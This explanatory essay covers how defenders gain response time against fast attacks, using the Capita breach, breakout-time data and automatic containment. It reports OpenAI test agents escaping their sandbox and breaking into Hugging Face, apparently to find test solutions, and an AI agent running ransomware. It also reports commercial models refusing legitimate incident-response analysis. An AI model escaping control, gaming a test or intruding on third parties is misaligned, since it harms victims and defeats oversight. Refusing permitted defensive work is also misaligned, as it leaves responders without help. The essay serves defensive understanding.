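# Restoring response time in systems attacked at machine speed

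## What warning time is and how an attack uses it up

An attack on a computer network, a market or a power grid is a series of steps, and a defender who interrupts it early enough loses little. Software now carries out some attacks faster than people can read an alert, agree on what it means and act on it, and it speeds up parts of many others. Engineers have several ways to give defenders more time: machines that respond on their own, automatic halts, deliberate delays, disconnection, and designs that keep an intruder from moving further into a system. Each has drawbacks, and supporters of the different methods disagree about which drawbacks are acceptable.

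Capita, a British outsourcing company, had early warning of an attack in March 2023 but responded too slowly to stop it. At 07:52 on 22 March an employee's laptop downloaded a malicious file. Eight minutes later security software raised a high-priority alert, which Capita aimed to answer within an hour. At 12:21 the intruder logged on with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful accounts on a Windows network. Capita's security team disconnected the laptop at 18:07 on 24 March, 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert, but by then the intruder no longer needed it. On 29 and 30 March the intruder extracted nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6.6 million people. On 31 March the intruder deployed ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Capita £14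 million and set out this timeline in its *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice*.

The ICO found that quarantining the device within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the intruder to a single device. This judgement is counterfactual, but the gap of 4 hours and 21 minutes between the alert and the administrator logon supports it. Capita objected that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately. The ICO replied that the process had already run long enough to fetch two more attack tools, and that a person still had to isolate the machine.

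### Warning time and response time

*Warning time* is the interval between the first detection of an attack and the last moment when anyone can prevent serious harm. *Response time* is the interval from that detection until containment is finished. *Containment* means action that stops an attack from spreading, such as isolating a machine or locking an account. The defender needs response time to be shorter than warning time.

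Intruders rarely land on the machine they want, so they usually extend their access from the first compromised machine or account to others, which security specialists call *lateral movement*. The *breakout time* is the time from the first compromise to the first such move. An organisation's *security operations centre* is the team that watches its alerts and starts the response.

Warning time depends on the action the defender plans to take, and it runs out sooner for simpler actions. Quarantining one laptop could have saved Capita only until about 12:21 on the first day. The theft of data began a week later. During that week Capita could still have prevented it, but only through the much bigger job of finding and evicting an intruder who had administrator rights. The company took three more devices offline on 28 March and declared a major incident the next morning, eight hours before the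 theft began.

Four stages fill the time between an intruder's first action and containment. Response time covers the last three.

- *Detection* runs from the intruder's first action to the alert. It took eight minutes at Capita. It can take much longer when no single event looks alarming: in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, credits the correlation of separate signals with exposing an AI-driven intrusion.
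- *Triage* is the check on whether an alert is real and how serious it is, including the time the alert spends in a queue. Capita often had one analyst on shift. From November 2022 the team answered fewer than 30% of its high-priority alerts within the one-hour target.
- *Decision* is the choice of a response by someone with the authority to order it. In many organisations the security operations centre lacks that authority, and other departments deliberate while the intruder works. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, puts much of the blame for successful ransomware attacks on this delay.
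- *Containment* is the action itself. At Capita it consisted of a quarantine command, a virus scan and a password change.

So the containment was quick, and nearly all of Capita's 58 hours was waiting. This kind of delay is hard to remove through engineering. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI speeds up an attacker's reconnaissance and search for weaknesses, but validating alerts and coordinating a response are harder to speed up because they involve several teams and a careless action can itself do damage.

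Capita's target was not unusually slack either. The ICO found that 16 other commercial security operations centres had published targets for alerts of the same grade ranging from 15 minutes to four hours, with a mean of just over one hour. These targets are for responding to an alert, and containment may be completed later.

### The rule P > D + R

Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned the race into a formula, and his book *Time Based Security* followed in 1999. By his own account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked it out on bar napkins in Warsaw while their hosts were five hours late. A system is secure when

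P > D + R

where P is the time that its protection holds against an attacker, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. Subtracting D from both sides gives P − D > R. If P ends at the point where serious harm becomes unavoidable, the left side is the warning time and the right side is the response time.

Schwartau explains the rule with a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm trips within a second. Dialling the police, checking the call and sending a car take 20 seconds each, and the drive takes at least another minute, so cautious robbers allow themselves two minutes. With P at zero the inequality cannot hold, and D + R becomes the *exposure time*, here 121 seconds, during which the thieves take what they can carry. He then calculates the exposure time for a network whose detector takes 10 seconds. Notifying the person on duty takes two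 minutes, that person needs five to reach a place where they can act, and the repair takes two. The total is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and managers have to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

He sets P to zero for networks too, because nobody has measured how long a firewall or a password will hold. This is prudent, but it leaves the left side of the inequality without a measured value. The security website Attrition.org, in a *Book review*, recommended the book to managers but complained that it offers no grounded method for applying the idea to a working network. The complaint still has some force, because engineers can time how long a vault door resists a cutting torch, but networks have no such rating. Breakout times averaged over many real intrusions now give a rough substitute for P, but they describe attackers more than any particular network, and the quickest attackers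 are much faster than the average.

### Delay helps only after detection

People who guard nuclear material use the same sum but count only the delay after an intruder is first detected, a refinement that matters a good deal for networks. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of teaching slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, calls this the principle of timely detection, which requires the response to take less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection. A wall that the intruder has already climbed unnoticed therefore adds nothing to the time available. The US military also counts delay from the first point of detection in its handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*.

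This principle leads to the *critical detection point*, the last point on an intruder's path at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a thief needs 3 minutes to cross a fence and a yard, 4 to force the building's door and 8 to open the vault, and that guards arrive 10 minutes after an alarm. If a sensor on the door raises the alarm, the thief still needs 12 minutes and the guards arrive in time, but if the first alarm comes from a sensor on the vault, the thief needs only 8 and they arrive too late. The door is therefore the critical detection point. If the fence has no sensor, making it higher doesn't give the guards any more time. Adding enough steel to the vault to delay the thief by another 3 minutes would leave 11 minutes after the vault alarm, which would make the vault the critical detection point.

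Capita's network had an equivalent warning at 13:06 on 23 March, when its security software detected malware recovering saved passwords on the laptop. This second warning came about a day too late for quarantining the laptop to stop the intruder, who already had an administrator account. The first alert had come early enough, but Capita responded too slowly to make use of it.

### A worked example

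Suppose an intruder takes 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second, the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 according to the security company CrowdStrike. Suppose also that the defender's only quick remedy is to cut off the first machine, so P ends at breakout. Detection takes 2 minutes, triage 15, the decision 20 and containment 10. The defender therefore needs 47 minutes, 18 more than are available. Counting from detection, the warning time is 27 minutes and the response time is 45.

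| Change | D + R (minutes) | P (minutes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 29 | 18 short |
| Instant detection | 45 | 29 | 16 short |
| Instant triage | 32 | 29 | 3 short |
| No wait for a decision | 27 | 29 | 2 to spare |
| No triage and no wait for a decision | 12 | 29 | 17 to spare |
| Protection time doubled | 47 | 58 | 11 to spare |

This defender would lose even with perfect detection, because the response alone takes longer than the whole attack. The intruder's path therefore has no critical detection point. Instant triage would not be enough either, as MalwareTech argues against firms that sell AI for triage alone. If the later steps take 30 minutes, an intruder with a 29-minute breakout time wins even when triage takes a few milliseconds. Removing the wait for a decision would stop an average intruder, but one three minutes faster would still win. Doubling P gives a better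 margin, provided the extra delay comes after the alert, because obstacles that slow the intruder only before the first sensor raise D by as much as they raise P.

The 20-minute wait for a decision is the price of human approval. It adds to R, so it has to earn its place, and it earns it by preventing containment of the wrong thing. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss if the attack escapes, and s the extra chance of escape that the wait creates. Let F be the cost of a mistaken containment and c the share of such mistakes that the approver catches. Approval is worth the wait when

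(1 − p) × c × F > p × s × L

In the example, s is close to one because the wait turns a narrow win into a clear loss. For an office laptop, F is perhaps an hour of one employee's work, so requiring approval is hard to justify. MalwareTech makes the same point about reversibility, noting that a defender can reconnect a machine but cannot undo the ransom of a network. For a computer that runs a chemical plant, F could be an emergency shutdown, and a 20-minute wait may be worthwhile. That depends largely on c, because if the approver accepts whatever the screen proposes, c is near zero and the wait has no benefit.

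### Five ways to change the sum

The most direct remedy is to act faster, which shrinks R. The extreme case is an *autonomous defender*, software that chooses and carries out defensive actions without approval at the time. People can keep different degrees of control over defensive software. A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it happens, while a *human on the loop* supervises and can override. An *action envelope* is the set of actions, with limits, that a responsible person has authorised a machine to take alone. Schwartau wanted management to give human administrators similar authority by agreeing beforehand that condition A calls for reaction B, so that the administrator would react first and telephone afterwards.

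Stopping automatically requires less judgement from the machine. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, whether or not anyone knows why. R no longer includes time for triage and decision, because a person made the decision when choosing the threshold. But harmless surges can also trip the breaker. If many organisations adopt the same threshold, they may all halt together in a *common-mode failure*, the simultaneous failure of many systems because they share a component, a rule or a setting. Autonomous defenders from a single supplier carry the same risk.

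A defender can also add *deliberate friction*, a delay or limit in normal operation that makes harmful activity take longer, such as a waiting period before a new administrator account becomes active. Because it applies to everyone, it raises P without anyone having to tell an intruder from a customer, but it also slows customers down every day.

Disconnection puts the valuable part of a system out of an intruder's reach. *Isolation* means disconnecting a computer or control network from all others while its service continues. It matters most for *operational technology*, the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and substations. *Islanding* is the electrical counterpart, in which part of a power grid separates and runs on its own generation. If an operator disconnects only after an alarm, the time this takes counts as part of R. Disconnecting in advance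 avoids that delay but gives up the benefits of the connection, which is why Schwartau rejected the permanent air gap for ordinary businesses.

The last remedy is to remove the path. If no credential on the first machine gives access to a second, P has no limit on that route, and the intruder's speed no longer matters there. Capita did not tier its administrator accounts, which would have kept the most powerful ones off ordinary machines where an intruder might capture their credentials. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), the company had received warnings about this weakness at least three times. It laid the foundations of tiering with Microsoft's help while recovering from the attack, and the ICO saw no practical reason why it could not have done so earlier.

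## How fast attacks move, and how much of that is due to AI

"Machine speed" can refer to how fast an attacker completes a single step, how long an intrusion into one organisation takes, or how fast an attack spreads across many victims. The fastest-spreading attacks on record were simple programs without AI. AI's clearest advantage is in single steps, where it can detect and correct a mistake within seconds. Some measurements exist for whole intrusions, but almost none compare AI with people, so AI's contribution is still disputed.

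### Worms needed no AI

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer with nobody directing it. The Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988, infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003, SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect. MalwareTech cites these figures to show that fully automatic attacks are old. Marcus Hutchins, who writes MalwareTech, stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017. WannaCry spread to somewhere between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because its kill switch turned off the encryption but not the copying.

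Worms are fast because they require almost no decision-making. Each copy tries the same flaw on the next address, and the attack works only where that flaw is still open. A language model would only slow this down. Hutchins estimates that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

Nobody can read an alert and respond to it in 8.5 seconds, so a defence against another Slammer has to be in place beforehand or act automatically. The attacks that do the most harm to individual companies usually work differently. Criminals often automate the break-in, but according to Hutchins, people still do most of what follows by hand: they look for passwords, take over more powerful accounts and move to other machines. If AI makes intrusions faster, it will mainly do so by taking over this manual work. Breakout time is the usual measure of how long the first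 part of this work takes.

### Breakout times have fallen every year since 2021

The 29-minute average for 2025 comes from CrowdStrike's announcement of its yearly threat report (2026), which also reports a fastest breakout of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. CrowdStrike's average for 2021 was 98 minutes, and *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the figures for the years between.

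| Year | Average breakout time (minutes) | Fall from the year before (minutes) | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 | | |
| 2022 | 84 | 14 | 17% |
| 2023 | 62 | 22 | 35% |
| 2024 | 48 | 14 | 29% |
| 2025 | 29 | 19 | 65% |

Hutchins reads this series as evidence against the importance of AI, because breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and have kept falling at a steady rate. But only the drop from 98 to 84 minutes clearly predates ChatGPT, and one interval is weak evidence of a trend. The decline has been steady in minutes, but the proportional drop was by far the largest in 2025. One would expect that if something new had started to help attackers that year, though it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

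Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter adversary operations, offers another explanation. He told Palmer that over the previous 18 months criminals had mostly been "logging in rather than hacking in", using stolen passwords to enter cloud services as if they were employees. An intruder who starts with a working account can skip the slow steps of planting malware and gaining privileges, which would shorten breakout times with or without AI.

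The averages also leave out attacks that defenders stop on the first machine, because an intrusion has a breakout time only if the intruder reaches a second machine or account. CrowdStrike attributes its findings to analysts who track more than 280 named adversaries, but its announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions behind the average or how widely breakout times varied. It also doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't, so the series cannot show what AI contributed. The company does report an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI, but they may have been no faster than other attackers.

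CrowdStrike sells software and services for responding quickly to attacks, and it attributes the acceleration to AI in its announcement. That commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the explanation than the reported times. Hutchins rejects the sales pitch but still uses 29 minutes as a working figure.

Microsoft makes the bolder claim that AI has cut the time attackers take to find passwords, move between machines and copy out data from "days to minutes", according to *Microsoft* (Coker, 2026), a news story about the company's *Digital Defense Report* of 1 October 2026. The story gives no measured times for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's series, in which the average breakout already took less than two hours in 2021, although Microsoft's phrase covers data theft as well. Microsoft, which also sells security products, recommends more investment in AI-based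 defences. Yet it says that none of the attack methods is new, and its own testers attribute most of the identity-system weaknesses they exploit to accounts with too much standing access.

AI may have helped attackers get into systems more than it has shortened breakout time. The share of incidents that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% in 2025 to 24% in 2026, and Microsoft thinks AI tools for finding software flaws are a likely reason. Faster discovery of flaws leads to more intrusions and gives defenders less time to fix the flaws, but it doesn't reduce the time they have to respond after an alert.

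### One step in 31 seconds

The best evidence that AI speeds up individual steps comes from an attack in June 2026, in which a criminal used an AI agent to break into a company's server, encrypt its configuration data and leave a ransom note. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, an analysis for the cloud security company Sysdig, calls this the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from end to end. Sysdig, which named the attacker JadePuffer, recovered the agent's timestamped commands. At 19:34:36 UTC the agent failed to log in to an account it had just created. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. It sent a 15-line correction for the actual fault 31 seconds after the failure, and the login worked 11 seconds after that.

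Clark writes that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. This is very likely true, but he didn't time anyone, so the size of the advantage is unknown. A criminal with a well-tested script might not have made the mistake.

The 31 seconds is also weak evidence of how long the operation took. Clark reports more than 600 separate pieces of code in "a compressed window" without saying how long the window was, and he mentions sessions that were weeks apart. The time saved by faster corrections depends on how much of an intrusion the attacker spends fixing errors rather than waiting or deciding what to do next.

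Expel, another security company, disputed that the attack had run itself. Its analyst Aaron Walton, quoted in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), stresses that a person still directed the model. This person was apparently an amateur, who let the agent encrypt the data without making sure anyone kept the key, and so could not have restored the data for a victim who paid. Clark himself said in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also had a database password that it hadn't taken from the victim's systems, which suggests someone had obtained it earlier. At that point Sysdig had seen no attacks on other victims.

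Walton is mainly concerned that people will blame the software instead of the criminal, and he is right that the criminal was responsible. His reply is less reassuring for defenders who have only minutes to respond, because a person who picks the target and then lets the agent work adds no time between the first foothold and the damage. Human direction does limit how many victims an attacker can handle, as long as someone has to choose and prepare for each one.

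### Four and a half days at Hugging Face

The fullest public record of an AI-run intrusion is of an accident during an OpenAI test in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, when agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's solutions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 recovered actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

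| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | First recovered action at 02:28 UTC, outside Hugging Face |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 | 3,892 | Agents move through the internal network |
| 13 | 1,130 | Hugging Face cuts off access; last action at 14:14 UTC |
| 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
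| 19 | | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 | | OpenAI discloses its part |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face. They averaged fewer than three recovered actions a minute over the whole period and just over five on the busiest day, rates that any script can exceed. The intrusion was fast because many agents worked at once and needed no sleep. Researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents had coordinated with one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). That works out to about 25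 recovered actions per agent. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), but the agents made so many attempts that a few successes were enough.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which summarizes a talk by OpenAI, reports that once inside, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator control of several clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours. The last part was the fastest. By noze's account, the agents had full control of one server at 19:53 on 11 July and of several clusters by 22:43. The intruder at Capita in 2023 was using a domain administrator account four and a half hours after the first malicious download. The two networks are too different for a fair comparison, but these times give no sign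 that hundreds of AI agents were faster than an ordinary criminal.

Hugging Face had more than two days to interrupt the agents, but most of that time passed before anyone understood what was happening. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, noze writes, but the alerts stayed at too low a priority and nobody connected them. According to the security training organisation SANS, the early probes, taken one at a time, fell below the thresholds for escalation. It was also a weekend. The company said on 16 July that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", and 13 July was a Monday, so containment probably followed within hours of staff recognising the attack. Counted from the first signal, the response could have taken as much as two and a half days. The improvements Hugging Face lists include an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the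 week.

AI helped the defenders twice. A language model correlated the signals, though belatedly, and AI agents then helped with the investigation. Hugging Face used the agents to analyze the attackers' log, reconstruct what had happened and list the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. That is its own estimate, and people didn't run a parallel investigation to check it against, but more than 17,000 events are too many to read by hand during an emergency. The events were also confusing; SANS describes logs full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. A faster investigation also speeds up containment, because responders can't lock an intruder out until they know which credentials to replace.

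Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable for this work, but they refused much of it, Forlini reports. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. Running the model on their own machines also avoids sending stolen credentials to an outside company.

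OpenAI took much longer than Hugging Face to notice the attack. Its technical report describes an alert on 27 June about agents in the same kind of test, which on-call staff advised there was no need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders took a compromised server offline, but testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the public internet by another route. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. On 25 July, six days after the alert that started its investigation, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly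 responsible. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the incident differs legally from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. Another clear difference is the rate of spread. The worm reached a tenth of the internet in a day, while OpenAI's agents compromised one company's platform and got into four accounts on other services in four and a half days. Neither this case nor JadePuffer shows AI spreading an attack from victim to victim nearly as fast as a worm.

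### How much of the speed comes from AI

Hutchins doubts that AI accounts for much of the speed of attacks. He argues that the routes from a first machine to control of a whole network are so similar that criminals could automate them with a simple script, but they haven't bothered because they succeed often enough by hand. He looked for a reliable benchmark comparing the breakout times of AI and human attackers and found none. He also cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, as evidence that the best AI available was not much good at carrying out whole intrusions.

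In that test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, and the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins puts the cost at $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and says a criminal could hire several people for that amount.

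Later test results weaken Hutchins's argument. AISI reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a simulated industrial network that no model had solved before. If the cost of an attempt stayed the same, the doubled success rate halves his estimate of the cost of a takeover, to between about $4,000 and $21,000. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes even later tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 came close to completing the full 32 steps. Models that anyone can download were about seven months behind on these networks. An attacker who runs one of them doesn't have to get past a provider's refusals, so criminals may soon have abilities that only the leading laboratories have today.

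So a failure rate of 70% is no longer a good reason for calm. But the newer results don't resolve his other doubt, because they still don't show how fast an AI attack is. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones". That estimate is the nearest thing to a human baseline for a whole intrusion, but it doesn't come from a timed trial. AISI also plots the models' progress against the amount of text they process, not against hours, so their speed can't be compared with the expert's.

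The simulated networks also lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that its evidence does not show how models will perform against defended companies. AISI plans tests with monitoring and real-time response, according to The Decoder. Models that have to avoid detection may have to work more slowly, and nobody knows by how much. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some evidence about defended companies, since the agents broke into a working company with real security tools. But they had OpenAI's computing power, and for much of the attack nobody acted on the tools' warnings.

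Hutchins's claim that organisations lose most of their time after the alert is better supported. Capita took 58 hours to isolate one laptop. OpenAI's staff looked into a warning two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and let the test go on. Hugging Face's tools raised alerts, which stayed at low priority over a weekend. A slower attacker would have made little difference in any of these cases, unless the attacker had been slower by days. Hutchins concludes that companies should put more effort into closing off the intruder's routes and less into buying AI to sort alerts, regardless of what is driving breakout times down.

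The cause still matters because it affects how far breakout times will fall. If stolen passwords explain most of the drop so far, breakout times may level off once most intruders log in that way. If AI is starting to do the work that criminals now do by hand, the average could keep falling towards the fastest case on record, 27 seconds. Cutting internal delays can be enough when an attacker takes 29 minutes to break out, but not when it takes 27 seconds, because a person can hardly read the alert in that time.

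## The case for defenders that act at machine speed

If an attack can do its harm within minutes, a defence that waits for someone's approval will act too late. Supporters of automatic response can concede that an analyst judges better than software and still argue that a fairly good decision after two minutes is worth more than an excellent one after two hours, especially if staff can later reverse the faster decision. D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender* reports that Microsoft, which sells such a system, studied dozens of ransomware cases and concluded that a security team has less than 20 minutes to act once an intruder starts deploying ransomware. Microsoft called a manual response in that time "near impossible".

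The security operations centre still has plenty to do under this approach. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) borrows the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In its scheme, simple automatic responses inside each system form the fast loop. The security operations centre is the slow loop, which works through the evidence in order and has more time to do so because the fast loop has already acted.

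### How quickly a defence has to react

The numerical case for automatic containment is older than AI attacks. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours, and most of their owners took 16 days to fix the flaw it used. In 2003 Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated how fast a defence would have had to react to contain it. They used a standard model of epidemics, in which i is the infected share of all vulnerable computers:

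di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The infection grows almost exponentially at first and slows when few uninfected computers remain. The contact rate β is the number of vulnerable computers that one infected machine finds per second. If a worm tries r random addresses per second and N of the 2³² possible internet addresses belong to vulnerable computers, then β = rN/2³². Code-Red tried about 10 addresses per second, so β was about 0.00084, and an infected computer needed 1/β seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim.

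The simulation compared two kinds of containment. In blacklisting, everyone ignores traffic from any computer that the defence has identified as infected. This held Code-Red to 1% of vulnerable computers only if the defence reacted to each new infection in less than 20 minutes, before the average infected machine had found a victim. With a longer delay, the worm eventually reached every vulnerable computer. In content filtering, everyone blocks traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code. A single detection then protects against all copies, so the defence had two hours to react. Both limits include detection time, so they correspond to D + R in Schwartau's formula.

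Faster worms leave defenders much less time. Against a worm that scans 1,000 addresses per second, even content filtering has to start within about two minutes. In the same model, SQL Slammer, whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, would have left about 12 seconds for blacklisting.

These figures assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues put filters on three-quarters of customer networks, Code-Red reached more than a quarter of vulnerable computers within a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry nearly all the traffic between other networks. But against a worm ten times as fast, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, even with a reaction time under a second. The worm spread through the 0.3% of paths that the filters didn't cover. Fast containment has the same weakness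 inside a company, where an intruder can keep working from any machine that the defensive software doesn't monitor.

A worm that picks addresses at random is a much simpler opponent than a person or an AI agent. Content filtering worked so well in the simulation because all copies of Code-Red looked alike. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code for every victim, filtering would do no better than blacklisting. The agent in the JadePuffer attack wrote new code as it went. A defender facing many such agents should therefore plan for the shorter of the two time limits and expect to contain machines and accounts one by one.

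### Two minutes at QNET

Commercial products now do this inside companies. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption collects signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. It groups related signals into a single incident, because a strange login and a strange file may each look harmless alone. It then estimates how likely the incident is to be a real attack and works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. If confidence is high enough, the software chooses an action. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can isolate a device, disable an account, or stop an account from reaching other computers. The software records each action in a log, from which staff can release the device or account after investigating. A device's isolation also expires after a set time, in case nobody releases it.

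Microsoft has published a timeline of one case, at the direct-selling company QNET, where a user opened a malicious file.

| Time | Event | Seconds after the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30–09:22 | User opens the file, and a built-in Windows tool downloads more malicious code | |
| 09:23:20 | The new code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | The software decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
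| 09:25:16 | Isolation begins | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

Capita needed 58 hours for the same action. No analyst at QNET acted during those 128 seconds, and the intruder never reached a second machine. But the 128 seconds are counted from the alert, which appeared up to 53 minutes after the user opened the file. By then the attacker's code was already running and had begun preparing to survive a restart. Nobody can know what the attacker would have done next, so the case shows how fast the software was but not how much damage it prevented.

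A 128-second response easily beats the average breakout time of 29 minutes if detection is prompt, but it is almost five times as long as the fastest breakout on record, 27 seconds. The software spent 102 of the 128 seconds correlating alerts and choosing a response, and only 12 on the isolation itself. It could act sooner on less evidence, but it would make more mistakes, so even a fully automatic defender has to trade speed against accuracy, though over seconds instead of hours.

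Few public figures on accuracy are available. Microsoft says it isolates devices only at a threshold that it keeps at 99% precision, so at most one isolation in 100 should affect a device that wasn't under attack. Cyber Security News reports a confidence threshold above 99.99% for Microsoft's technology and an average of three minutes to halt a ransomware attack. These thresholds may measure different things, since the confidence that software assigns to a decision differs from the share of its decisions that are right. The difference matters to a customer, who could face one mistake in 100 actions or one in 10,000. Microsoft supplied the QNET measurements and the 99% figure itself, without saying how many isolations the figure covers. Precision also excludes attacks that the software missed or was too unsure to stop.

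### Rules, trained policies and language models

The simplest automatic defenders follow fixed rules. Finner and colleagues describe systems that keep measuring their own behaviour and respond when a measurement leaves its permitted range, for example by restarting a component from a clean copy. The owner sets the range according to how much risk is acceptable. Such a system doesn't need to decide whether the cause was an attack or a fault, so it responds quickly and is easy to check. But a rule covers only what its author foresaw, and an intruder who learns the limits can stay inside them.

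A policy trained by reinforcement learning tries many actions in training and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. It can learn combinations that no one would write down as a rule, but it can also learn to take drastic action on weak evidence. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a research system meant to prevent this. The system first learns cause-and-effect relations from past records and turns them into a map of permitted steps, so that it cannot take a disruptive action before gathering the required evidence. Two policies then examine each case, one looking for threats and the other trained to be cautious. Their disagreement feeds into a score that determines whether the system acts alone or refers the case to a person.

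Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. The system wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, a large improvement on three earlier systems, which flagged between 8.4% and 11.2%. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct. However, recorded traffic can't react to the defender. An intruder who loses one account can switch to another, and this test didn't measure how well the system would cope with that.

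Language models are the most flexible of the three because they can make sense of evidence in forms that nobody prepared them for, which is why Hugging Face could use them to reconstruct an unfamiliar attack. But their judgement can be unstable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 judged whether code contained a security flaw. Renaming parts of the code changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding irrelevant library functions changed it in about one in four. GPT-4 is several generations old and newer models are probably steadier, but an attacker still writes much of what a defensive model reads. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests that defenders trap AI intruders with prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the intruders will read.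 He warns that defenders must test their own agents against the same trick.

A defender can combine these methods, for example by having a language model investigate and propose a response while fixed rules decide whether the software may carry it out. The attacker could then mislead the model without being able to trigger actions that the rules forbid.

### What the DARPA contests tested

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run two contests for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, seven machines attacked one another's programs while repairing their own, and a system called Mayhem won. Ghanem describes the contest as the first hacking tournament held entirely between machines, which found, exploited and patched flaws within seconds.

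The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. Ghanem reports accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws that the systems found, but the figure is probably a share of all 63 planted flaws, since 43 out of 63 rounds to 68% and no whole number out of 54 does.

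Both contests tested patching, but only the first did so under live attack, and its machines were protecting programs written for the contest. Neither required a machine to find an intruder in a working company and decide which accounts to lock. The results are strong evidence that software can repair other software without approval, but only indirect evidence that it can contain an intrusion.

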